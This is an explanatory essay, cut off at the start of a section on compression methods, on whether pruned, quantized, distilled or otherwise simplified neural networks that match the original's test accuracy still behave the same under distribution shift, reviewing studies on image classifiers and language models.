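# Whether a simplified neural network with the same test accuracy behaves the same off distribution

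## What it means to simplify a network and to preserve its behavior

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are the numbers it multiplies signals by as they pass between layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Large networks have billions of weights, so they take a lot of memory and energy to run and are nearly impossible to interpret. Engineers make smaller or coarser versions to reduce memory and energy use, and researchers make simpler versions to find out what a network computes. The trained network is the *original model*, and any such version made from it is a *simplified model*. A simplified model is a *proxy* when someone studies or tests it in place of the original.

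The usual evidence that a simplification did no harm is a score on held-out examples. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical case. The team's image classifiers averaged 76.68% on the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, and 76.46% after the team stored the weights as 8-bit integers. Despite these similar scores, the two versions may still behave differently on pictures unlike the test set, depending partly on how the simplification works.

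### Four ways to simplify

*Pruning* removes weights from a network by multiplying them by a mask of ones and zeros, which leaves some weights unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Magnitude pruning, the simplest rule, drops the weights closest to zero and needs no data to pick them. Other rules run some inputs through the network first and score each weight by its size times the signal that reaches it, so they can drop even a large weight if its input is close to zero. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, used both kinds of rule and retrained the remaining weights after each round of pruning. This retraining fits the pruned network to the correct labels and does not reward it for making the same mistakes as the original network.

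With large language models, developers often skip the retraining and rely on *calibration data*, the sample of inputs that decides what a simplification keeps. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, describe the common practice as 128 unlabeled passages of 2,048 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also give the problem that these methods share. Take one layer with weight matrix W, and let X hold the signals that reach it while the calibration text passes through the model. The method looks for a simplified matrix Ŵ that makes

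‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible, subject to a size target. That quantity is the summed squared difference between the layer's old outputs and its new ones, on that text.

The choice of calibration text affects how well a pruned model performs. Williams and Aletras drew ten random calibration samples from a single web corpus and pruned the same 7-billion-weight model with each. Its accuracy on one test of whether a sentence follows from another ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%, though the test is small and noisy. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, found a much larger effect when they changed the kind of text. They removed 60% of the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The pruned model kept 0.4% of the original's score on coding problems when calibrated on ordinary web text, compared with 52.3% when calibrated on an even mix of general,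 commonsense, code and math text. Average accuracy on commonsense questions varied by only 2.85 points across the strategies they compared, so the choice would have seemed hardly to matter judging by that average alone. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration data, kept only 9.5% of the original's scores across all four skills without retraining, against 40% for a calibrated method on plain web text.

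*Quantization* keeps every weight but stores it coarsely. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set out the standard scheme. Pick a step size s, an offset z and a number of bits b, which allows 2ᵇ different codes. Each weight w then gets the code

q = clip(round(w/s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1),

and the network computes with ŵ = s(q − z) in its place. With four bits, a step of 0.1 and an offset of 8, the available values run from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.237 is 2.37 steps, which rounds to 2, gets the code 10 and comes back as 0.2. The error is 0.037, and rounding alone can never move a weight by more than half a step, here 0.05. A weight of 1.2 falls off the end of the grid and comes back as 0.7. A larger step would rescue it, at the price of rougher values for all the others.

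Plain rounding keeps each weight close to its original value and uses no data. *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026) proves that rounding with a well-chosen step size minimizes the squared error in the weights. Rounding is no longer optimal when the goal is to match a layer's outputs on calibration text, as it is in GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods. Developers can also continue training a network with the rounding in place, using labeled data.

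Matching outputs on calibration text has a weak spot, which Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, worked out. If one input to a layer stays near zero throughout the calibration text, an error in its weight costs almost nothing. Suppose the weight is off by 0.05 and the input hovers around 0.01: the output moves by 0.0005. New text that drives the same input up to 10 moves the output by 0.5, a thousand times as much. In matrix form the loss, averaged over n tokens, is

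tr((Ŵ − W) H (Ŵ − W)ᵀ), with H = XXᵀ/n,

so the calibration text enters only through H, which records how strong the inputs are and how they vary together. A different kind of text means a different H, and the weights that were best under the old one need not be best under the new. In an illustration with a 1-billion-weight Llama model at 2 bits, Zhao and colleagues altered codes in a way that raised the loss on the calibration text by 1.78% and lowered it on another corpus by 15.11%. These are errors in a layer's outputs and not yet changed answers.

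*Distillation* trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the original, the teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the standard objective as a weighted sum, α·L_NLL + (1 − α)·L_KD. The first term penalizes departures from the correct label, and the second penalizes departures from the teacher's whole list of probabilities. If the teacher rates a photograph 70% cat, 25% fox and 5% dog, the second term trains the student to match all three numbers. At α = 0 the teacher's outputs are the only target. Distillation needs no calibration set, but it needs a distillation set, the inputs on which the student learns from the teacher's answers. The objective places no direct constraint on the student away from those inputs. In the experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the match between student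 and teacher always fell short of 100%, even when they had the same architecture.

*Interpretation-driven simplification* reduces a network's internal states or connections so that a person can understand what remains. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have attention layers that compare vectors called queries and keys to determine which earlier words to draw on. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) collected these vectors for 1,000 training sequences, then either projected them onto a few main directions or replaced each one with the nearest of a limited number of cluster centers. They also tried a change that requires no data, letting the layer attend only to the single highest-scoring word.

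Other researchers cut connections. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. *MechRL* (2026) describes a test in which researchers run a prompt through the model while replacing the activity of every connection outside the circuit with its activity on an altered prompt, then compare the prediction with the full model's. The score for that comparison is called *faithfulness*, and it is always measured on some collection of prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) makes the distribution of prompts part of the definition, which two circuits with few connections in common can both meet. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to represent a model's internal activations using a few active features out of many. A *replacement model*, used in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, is a copy of a network with some parts replaced by more readable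 approximations.

| Simplification | What it tries to match | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning with retraining | Correct labels | None to choose weights; training data to retrain |
| Calibrated pruning of language models | Each layer's outputs | Calibration text |
| Plain rounding | The weights | None |
| GPTQ, AWQ | Each layer's outputs | Calibration text |
| Distillation | The original's output probabilities, sometimes also the labels | A distillation set |
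| Projecting or clustering internal states | The internal states | A sample of inputs, which serves as calibration data |
| One-word attention | Nothing; it is a fixed rule | None |
| Circuits | The original's predictions on one task | Prompts for that task |

### What there is to preserve

*Test accuracy* is the share of correct answers on held-out data drawn like the training data. Inputs drawn in some other way are *off distribution*, and the change is a *distribution shift*. A shift can degrade an image without changing its content, as in ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ordinary ImageNet test photographs that have been pixelated, blurred or covered with artificial fog. It can also bring in a new domain. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers of diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs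 from a type of camera not in the training data. A shift can also make the inputs harder while the rule stays the same. Friedman and colleagues trained small models to supply the right closing bracket in strings nested at most 10 deep, then tested them on strings that could nest up to 20 deep. The original models were nearly perfect on new strings no deeper than those in training, and about 75% accurate on deeper ones.

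*Robustness* is how well a model's accuracy holds up under a shift of this kind. Robustness and test accuracy both compare a model's answers with the correct ones, whereas *fidelity* is how closely the simplified model matches the original, even where the original is wrong. The simplest measure of fidelity is *agreement*, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. Finer measures compare the probabilities the models assign to every possible answer, so they also detect changes too small to change which answer the model gives. A *flip* is an input on which the two models give different answers.

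A simplified network can gain robustness while losing fidelity to the original. Suppose the original labels 60% of foggy photographs correctly and the simplified version labels 70% correctly. The simplified version is the better classifier in fog, but the two must disagree on at least a tenth of the photographs. That is fine for someone who only wants to sort photographs, but someone who studies the simplified version to learn where the original fails will miss some of the failures. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) mentions more routine uses in which only matching the original matters, such as serving stored answers and checking a new version of a system against the old one.

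### Why equal scores leave so much open

Two models that are each 95% accurate on 10,000 images both get 500 wrong, but they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 1,000 images. If they fail on the same 500 and give the same wrong labels, they agree on every image. They disagree on 500 if they fail on the same images but always give different wrong labels, and on 1,000 if they never fail on the same image. If their errors were statistically independent, both would be wrong on only about 25 images, and they would disagree on about 950 or more.

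Two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ disagree on a fraction of inputs between |e₁ − e₂| and min(e₁ + e₂, 1). This range widens as accuracy falls. Two models that both score 60% on a harder set can disagree on 80% of it, and two that both score 20% can disagree on all of it. Matching accuracy off distribution is therefore a good test of robustness, but a weaker guarantee of fidelity than matching accuracy on easy data.

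The same arithmetic makes raw agreement hard to interpret. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. Accuracy alone produces this difference, since neither model was trained to copy the 95% model. To control for this, they distill a second student from an unrelated teacher and check whether the first student agrees with its own teacher more than the second student agrees with that same teacher.

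This kind of cancellation occurs in real evaluations. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 published comparisons of a quantized language model with its original on a given task. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of these the two models got different items right. Across the 145, the median share of items that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right. Small tests produce such ties by chance more easily than large ones, so the median is the safer guide. Both figures exclude cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

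Accuracy on held-out data estimates accuracy on further data drawn in the same way. The estimate can't be assumed to hold for pixelated photographs or images from a new camera. Assuming that a simplified network still matches the original on such images would require a reason to think that models which match on the test set also match elsewhere.

D'Amour and colleagues gave the best-known argument against assuming that models with the same test accuracy behave the same off distribution. They called a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. In one of their examples, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit the counts equally well, but the resulting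 forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies were trained identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ImageNet their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's ordinary test accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would do on the altered images. The size of the effect depended on the alteration, and when the brightness was changed the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

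The copies also gave different answers. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, two copies disagreed on average about 51% of the pictures, against 24.5% on ordinary test images of the same kinds of object. Some of that rise occurred because the copies were only 26% accurate on ObjectNet and so had many more wrong answers to differ over. Copies of a larger model first trained on a far bigger image collection disagreed less, but still differed on 25.3% of the ObjectNet pictures, against 9.4% of the ordinary ones. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) takes the general point as a premise and examines how much stronger the evidence must be to call one medical-imaging model better than another.

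The argument also applies to simplification, but less strongly. A simplification that keeps the test score produces one of the many models with that score, and the score does not determine which one. But the 50 copies started from different random weights, whereas a pruned or quantized network starts from the original's weights, and methods that match layer outputs impose many more constraints than a test score does. Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruned networks were closer to their parent than a separately trained network was. A distilled student is more like the 50 copies because it typically starts from new random weights. Underspecification is therefore a reason to doubt that behavior survives simplification, but the size of the change must be measured case by case.

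Researchers have drawn different conclusions from that doubt. Hooker and colleagues hold that equal accuracy hides real changes in behavior, concentrated in a small part of the data and in poor-quality images. Others think the outcome depends on the method, because rounding weights, deleting most of them, and training a new network depart from the original in different ways and to different degrees. Still others treat a simplified model as usable within checkable limits. For Singh, this means setting the largest tolerable difference in accuracy beforehand, then testing enough items to rule out a larger one.

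## The case that equal test accuracy hides losses under distribution shift

The view that a steady test score can hide real losses off distribution still rests largely on two studies of pruning. When Hooker and colleagues first posted theirs, then titled *Selective Brain Damage*, in November 2019, engineers could remove half of an image classifier's weights and lose less than a percentage point of test accuracy. The common explanation was that large networks carry many weights they do not need. Hooker and colleagues, who last revised their study in September 2021, asked whether the small loss was spread evenly across all images or concentrated in some. In 2021, Liebenwein and colleagues asked how much pruning a network could take before it lost accuracy on noisy, blurred or foggy images.

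### Thirty networks at each level of pruning

Even without pruning, two networks trained from different random seeds disagree on many images, so comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network would prove little. Hooker and colleagues therefore trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet without pruning and another 30 at each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. Average accuracy fell from 76.68% without pruning to 75.87% with half the weights removed and 72.60% with 90% removed.

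They then checked each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, counting a class as affected if its accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. Pruning affected 170 classes at 50% and 637 at 90%. With the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would be counted by chance, so perhaps a third of the 170 are false alarms, but few of the 637.

The study's best-known measure compares the label that the 30 unpruned networks most often give a test image with the label that the 30 pruned networks most often give it. If the two labels differ, the image is a *pruning identified exemplar*. At 50% pruning, 2,193 of the 50,000 test images (4.4%) met this definition. Many of them had a wrong label in the dataset, were of poor quality or showed several objects, and people also found them hard to classify. Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruned networks keep their average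 accuracy by giving up accuracy on rare and atypical images.

If that is right, pruned networks should do especially badly on images that are unusual by design. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, the set of artificially degraded photographs. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy by 40.12% on images with impulse noise (scattered pixels turned black or white), by 29.71% on images with shot noise, a grainier kind, and by only 5.3% on ordinary test images. These reductions are relative to the unpruned networks' accuracy on the same images. (The article's main text gives the 40% figure for shot noise, but its appendix gives it for impulse noise.)

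Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to fairness in a follow-up paper, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. They found that overall accuracy hid disproportionately high errors on a small subset of examples and that compression worsened the treatment of underrepresented groups.

### Weak points in the evidence

The 40% loss occurred at 90% pruning, where the networks had already lost four points on ordinary images, so test accuracy was not equal and gave a faint sign of the damage. Test accuracy nearly matches at 30% and 50% pruning, but Hooker and colleagues give ImageNet-C figures only for 70% and 90%, so their results are weak evidence about lighter pruning. Relative losses also look large when the starting accuracy is low. For example, a fall from 30% to 18% is a 40% relative loss and a 12-point absolute one. Twelve points would still be three times the loss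 on ordinary images, so the damage at 90% pruning is real.

They tested every level of pruning on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.62% at 50% pruning. That is a relative loss of 30%, but only about 20 photographs, from about 67 correct to about 47. The drop is in the direction the theory predicts, but a difference this small is weak evidence.

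A deeper problem with the count of exemplars is that it would include some pictures even if nobody had pruned anything. Suppose 16 of the 30 unpruned networks label a picture a wolf and 14 label it a husky, while the pruned networks split 14 to 16. The picture is an exemplar, although the two groups hardly differ. Any two groups of 30 networks will differ like this on some pictures.

Hooker and colleagues' results on quantization suggest how common such pictures are. Storing the weights in half precision (16 bits) changes a typical weight by at most about 0.05% and barely affects accuracy. Yet it produced 2,019 exemplars, against 2,193 for removing half the weights. Rounding this slight seems unlikely to change the majority label of one image in 25. More likely, most of the 2,019 reflect ordinary variation between training runs. If so, removing half the weights adds about 174 exemplars, or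 0.35% of the test set. This subtraction is crude, since the two causes may not simply add up, and the proper control would be to compare two groups of 30 unpruned networks. Even so, little of the 2,193 can safely be attributed to pruning.

The same doubt applies to what the exemplars look like. Networks disagree on mislabeled, blurry and cluttered pictures even without pruning, so these pictures would dominate the list in a comparison of any two groups of networks. The design also can't show how often a network disagrees with its own pruned copy, because the pruned and unpruned networks come from separate training runs.

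In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on text, with 30 networks per setting and 9,840 training runs in all. They pruned BERT, an early transformer, and the BiLSTM, an older recurrent design, by eight methods, some of which reset the surviving weights to their initial values, as in lottery-ticket pruning. For BERT, the effect of pruning is clearly distinguishable from noise. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, magnitude pruning with fine-tuning turned 3% of the items into exemplars at 20% pruning, 6% at 50%, 12% at 70% and 16% at 90%. For the BiLSTM on film reviews, the same method gave 5% at every level from 20% to 99%. Since that share didn't change even when nearly all the weights were removed, it can't be due to the loss of weights. It looks like what retraining or a new set of seeds would produce.

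Tropeano and colleagues also report that accuracy falls much further on exemplars than on the data as a whole. This largely follows from the definition. Where the two majority labels match, the majority's accuracy cannot change, so any net loss has to fall on the exemplars. Two other findings are more informative. Exemplars appeared in both common and rare classes, roughly in proportion to class size except in the most frequent classes. So if pruning does hurt a "long tail", the tail consists of odd examples, not simply rare categories. Exemplars were also concentrated among the training examples with the highest influence scores, making up to 80–100% of the top group for BERT. The score measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label during training, so a high score also marks an example as hard.

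### How much pruning survives a shift

Liebenwein and colleagues compared each network with its own pruned versions, which removes the problem of separate populations. They trained a network to completion, removed a fixed share of its remaining weights, and retrained it for as many passes through the data as in the original training. They then repeated the removal and retraining, and tested the network from every round on clean and corrupted images. Most of the networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Others worked on ImageNet, and one labeled individual pixels in Pascal VOC, a set of street and household scenes.

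They summarized the results with a quantity called *prune potential*, the largest share of weights one can remove before error on some kind of data rises by more than a set margin δ:

P(θ, D) = max over c of (1 − ‖c‖₀ / ‖θ‖₀), subject to E[ℓ(y, f_{c⊙θ̂}(x)) − ℓ(y, f_θ(x))] ≤ δ.

θ is the vector of original weights, c is the mask of ones and zeros, and θ̂ is the vector of weights after retraining. ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. E is the average over inputs x and correct labels y drawn from the distribution D, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Liebenwein and colleagues set δ at half a percentage point.

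A companion measure, *excess error*, is the rise in a network's error when the data shift from the training distribution D to another distribution D′:

e(θ, D′) = E_{D′}[ℓ(y, f_θ(x))] − E_D[ℓ(y, f_θ(x))].

If the pruned network's excess error is ê, the difference ê − e is the error added by pruning that does not appear in the clean test score. Suppose the original is wrong on 8% of clean images and 25% of foggy ones, so its excess error is 17 points. A version with 70% of the weights removed is wrong on 8.3% and 26.5%, an excess of 18.2 points. Pruning therefore adds 0.3 points of error on clean images, which is within the half-point margin, but 1.5 points in fog, which is outside it and 1.2 points more than on clean images.

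The table gives prune potentials, in percent, for magnitude pruning of single weights.

| Network | Data | Clean images | Corrupted images, average | Corrupted images, worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet22 | CIFAR-10 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 24.9 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 0.0 |
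| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 81.6 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| DeeplabV3 | Pascal VOC | 58.9 | 11.6 | 0.0 |

The top two rows are the strongest evidence. VGG16 and WRN16-8 could each lose 98% of their weights and keep their accuracy on clean images. On corrupted images, VGG16 could lose only 80.9% on average, while WRN16-8 could still lose 95.7%. Pruning both networks as far as clean accuracy allowed would therefore have reduced VGG16's accuracy on corrupted images but hardly affected WRN16-8's.

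The zeros in the last column mean that even the lightest pruning tried lost more than half a point on at least one kind of corruption. The average loss was modest. For ResNet20, the difference in excess error reached a little over 2 points with single weights removed and a little over 3 with whole filters removed (groups of weights that act together as one detector).

Half a point is also a strict margin off distribution. D'Amour and colleagues' identically trained networks, which nobody had pruned, varied by several times as much on heavily pixelated images. Retraining alone could push a network across a half-point line on one corruption or another, and the worst case over many corruptions will tend to find the unluckiest. Liebenwein and colleagues reran the ResNet20 analysis with margins from 0 to 5 points. The prune potentials rose as the margin loosened, but they still varied a great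 deal from one corruption to another. The column of averages is therefore the safer guide, and it shows a loss for every network in the table. (Filter pruning gave a few exceptions. ResNet18 could lose only 13.7% of its weights that way on clean images, and the figure for corrupted images was almost the same, 13.5%.)

Noise did the most harm. ResNet20's prune potential fell to almost zero with Gaussian, impulse or shot noise, while on JPEG-compressed images the network tolerated pruning about as well as on clean ones. In *Robustness in compressed neural networks for object detection*, Cygert and Czyżewski found a similar pattern in detectors meant for self-driving cars. Compression made the detectors much worse with additive noise but only slightly worse with blur. Whether a pruned network is less robust therefore depends on the type of corruption, even for a single network, and a benchmark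 that averages over corruptions will understate the bad cases.

### Closer to its parent than to a stranger

Liebenwein and colleagues' results are more favorable to pruning when it comes to how closely a pruned network matches its parent. They compared each pruned network with its parent, using a separately trained network of the same design as a baseline. In one test they hid 90% of each picture's pixels, keeping only those that mattered most to the parent's answer. The pruned networks still gave confident, correct answers, but the separately trained network did not. The parent could also use the pixels that mattered most to its pruned versions, which suggests that the parent and pruned networks rely on similar features. The same trend held when the team chose the pixels on corrupted images.

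In another test, they added random noise to 1,000 test images 100 times and counted how often two networks gave the same label. The pruned networks again agreed with their parent clearly more often than the separately trained one did, though less often as more weights were pruned. Once pruning had removed enough weights to lower a network's accuracy on clean images, its similarity to the parent in the pixel test disappeared.

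These findings are consistent with the losses in accuracy, because a pruned network can behave mostly like its parent and still make two or three extra errors per hundred noisy images. A separately trained network is also a lenient comparison, because D'Amour and colleagues' copies often disagreed with one another.

### Training for the shift

Liebenwein and colleagues then asked whether small networks are inherently fragile or only fragile because of their training. They repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10, but randomly corrupted the images during both the original training and every round of retraining. They used eight kinds of corruption for training, including impulse noise, motion blur and snow, and held out others for testing, including Gaussian noise, fog and JPEG compression.

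Most of the losses disappeared. VGG16 could now lose 97.0% of its weights on the unseen corruptions, the same as on the corruptions it had trained on, and 96.8% on the worst unseen one, up from zero. ResNet20 could lose 84.7% on average and 72.6% on the worst corruption. Filter pruning benefited less, and under the simplest filter rule VGG16 could lose only 41.5% on average and still nothing on the worst corruption.

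The unseen corruptions resembled the seen ones, though. Both groups contained noise, blur, weather and digital effects, so a network tested on Gaussian noise might already have been trained on impulse noise, which is similar. Liebenwein and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the losses to return on corruptions of a different kind. They did not test that expectation, but it seems reasonable.

They therefore recommend not pruning where unexpected shifts may occur, pruning moderately where the shifts are partly known, and pruning fully only where training can cover all of them. They also recommend holding out a distribution as well as a test set, for instance by keeping a few kinds of corruption out of training. This advice is cautious given average losses of 2 or 3 points, and an application such as sorting holiday photographs could ignore it. It is easier to defend for a car's vision system,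 where accuracy under a particular kind of noise may matter more than average accuracy.

### Does spare capacity protect unusual inputs?

Both studies suggest a similar explanation. A large network needs only some of its weights to handle typical inputs, and the rest help with rare and atypical ones. A test set consists mostly of typical inputs, so pruning those other weights hardly changes the test score, and the loss appears only on unusual inputs.

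Some evidence fits this explanation. WRN16-8, which has wider and fewer layers than the other CIFAR-10 networks, lost the least under corruption. On language models, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing attention heads that looked redundant on a standard text collection greatly reduced how many training passages a model would repeat word for word, while its score on that collection held steady or improved. Reciting a particular passage is among a language model's most atypical skills, so the explanation predicts this sort of loss. Removing heads at random sometimes cut memorization even more, but it also made the model much worse at predicting text. GPT-2-XL's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.08 to 146.82.

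But Liebenwein and colleagues' own experiments count against the idea that a pruned network is simply too small to be robust. After training on corrupted images, a ResNet20 with about 85% of its weights removed kept up with its robustly trained parent on most corruptions. The small network therefore had enough capacity for robust behavior but needed training aimed at it. Liebenwein and colleagues accept this and suggest instead that extra weights make ordinary training more likely to find a solution that happens to be robust. Data augmentation (training on deliberately altered inputs) can then provide that robustness explicitly, but only against shifts that someone thought to include.

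Liebenwein and colleagues also argue somewhat circularly when they call WRN16-8 "genuinely" overparameterized because it tolerates pruning even on corrupted images, which restates the finding without explaining it. VGG16 had just as much spare capacity on clean images but fared far worse on corrupted ones. They put ResNet101 in the same robust class as WRN16-8, although ResNet101's prune potential was zero on its worst corruption.

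Other explanations don't depend on the network having stored rare cases. Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, trace unequal losses between groups to how steeply a group's error responds to changes in the weights and how close its members lie to the decision boundary. On this account, pruning disturbs the weights and inputs near a boundary cross it first. Atypical inputs often lie near one. Good, Lin and colleagues, in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, propose that pruning widens existing differences in how well a network recognizes each class, so it gets relatively worse at classes it recognized badly and relatively better at those it recognized well.

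If pruning deletes a network's stored knowledge of rare cases, the network should get those cases wrong however we ask about them. But if pruning only slightly shifts its outputs on borderline cases, asking differently should often recover the right answer. This is easier to check in language models because we can ask them the same question in several ways.

### Pruned language models

"Off distribution" is harder to define for a language model, because its training text is vast and usually unpublished. *TAPIOCA* (2026), which reports cases where removing layers suited to a task improves performance under shift, treats the task a model was fine-tuned on as in distribution and other benchmarks as off distribution. Most recent studies of pruned language models use an even looser definition, comparing an easy or common test with a harder or rarer one, so their results are evidence about hidden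 losses in general more than about distribution shift in the strict sense.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on the same questions in different formats. They compared its accuracy before and after removing half its weights with Wanda, a popular pruning method that relies on calibration text. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8% when the model chose from four options, and from 46.9% to 37.8% when it had to write the answer unaided. The drop was still larger for written answers after the team adjusted for the different starting accuracies.

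The loss also depended heavily on language. The pruned model lost 1.1 points on open questions in English and 21.3 in Swahili. A developer who tested only in English, or only with multiple choice, would have seen almost no loss.

In most of these failures, the pruned model still retained the answer. When it could no longer answer a question unaided but still got it right as multiple choice, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among all possible next tokens, and only the top-ranked token was output. Given ten attempts at each question, the original model answered 57.0% of questions correctly at least once, and the pruned model 56.3%. Adding a single worked example to the prompt shrank the gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. These results favor the borderline account over the deletion account. The evidence is weaker in Bengali and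 Telugu, where ten attempts recovered only 12% of the pruned model's failures, compared with 59% in Swahili. Wen and colleagues think some of the loss in those two languages may be genuine.

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) also finds that pruning harms a model's ability to write answers more than its ability to choose among them. It attributes the difference to the last step of the computation, where small changes in the model's internal scores become larger changes in its probabilities. A mistake can also affect the rest of a written answer, because each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next.

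Something similar happens in models that reason at length before answering. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) finds that under moderate pruning, a substantial share of the lost accuracy comes from models that fail to stop reasoning. They often reach the correct answer, then repeat themselves until they hit the length limit without giving a final answer. Methods that don't change the weights can recover much of this loss. Heavier pruning removes some of the ability itself, and only further training restores it.

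The loss from pruning can also depend on how hard the test is. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed parts of the feed-forward layers, the blocks that process each token separately, and counted a problem as solved if any of 512 attempts succeeded, which is a generous standard. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, the pruned models kept 98.8% of the original's score at 10% pruning and 97.5% at 30%. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, they kept 98.0% at 10% but only 67.6% at 30%. The HumanEval+ score at 30% therefore barely reflected the loss on harder problems. Easy exercises with 512 attempts leave little room for a loss to show, which explains part of the contrast. But losing about a third of the score on the harder set despite all those attempts is difficult to explain as a reshuffling of near ties.

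Average scores can also miss damage to task-specific parts of a network. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Sumanathilaka (2026) found that removing whole components could disable a known circuit or reverse its effect, and that a model with a reversed circuit could look less damaged than another model when judged by perplexity. Sumanathilaka suggests that such damage may surface only under distribution shift or further training. This hypothesis is plausible because other parts of the network can compensate for a broken circuit on ordinary text.

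*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports that pruning can make a language model choose stereotyped answers much more often while barely changing its perplexity, the usual check on such a model. Rath and Maliakkal gave three models 12,148 questions about people of different ages, religions, races and so on. None of the questions contained enough information to answer, so the right response was always that one cannot tell. The stereotype score is the share of valid responses that picked the stereotyped option instead. Removing half the weights of Mistral-7B with Wanda raised perplexity by only 3.5%, from 4.37 to 4.52, but raised the stereotype score from 0.282 to 0.519, well above the 0.333 or so expected from random guessing.

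Of the three models, only Mistral at 50% pruning combined steady perplexity with a large rise in bias. At the same level of pruning, the bias score stayed at 0.065 for Gemma-2-9b and fell slightly from 0.149 to 0.144 for Phi-3.5-mini, even though their perplexity had risen by 46.5% and 27.6%. At 70% pruning both scores rose steeply, but perplexity had by then risen more than sevenfold for Gemma and more than fourfold for Phi, so the damage was already obvious.

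That one case does not look like sampling noise. Rath and Maliakkal asked each question five times and selected those on which the unpruned model never chose the stereotype. Mistral chose it at least once on 41.07% of these questions after 50% pruning, but on only 0.83% after 10% pruning. Random variation between runs can hardly account for more than that 0.83%. After 50% pruning, the figure was 1.30% for Gemma and 7.85% for Phi.

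Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that are most active on ordinary text and discards others that helped the model withhold judgment. This is the spare-capacity explanation applied to caution about ambiguous questions instead of rare images. It would explain Mistral's result, but they did not test it directly, and it leaves open why Gemma and Phi stayed cautious after Wanda removed the same share of their weights. Calibration may be part of the answer. They calibrated all their Wanda runs on general web text, and they acknowledge that other data might have changed how much bias appeared.

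## The case that a suitable method keeps or improves robustness

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) attributed the losses that Hooker and Liebenwein had reported to unsuitable pruning methods, starting networks with too little spare capacity, or both. They hypothesized that a suitable method, applied to a large enough network, produces a compact network about as accurate and robust as the same network trained without compression, or better.

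The objection that the pruning method was unsuitable applies to Hooker and colleagues, who pruned gradually during training. It applies less well to Liebenwein and colleagues, who used one method that Diffenderfer and colleagues themselves describe as lottery-ticket style. Diffenderfer's group points instead to network size, since the smaller networks lost more robustness. Size could explain ResNet20's losses, but not those of VGG16, which had ample spare capacity on clean images.

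### Six ways to make a small network

The methods differ mainly in which weights the small network inherits and how much training follows.

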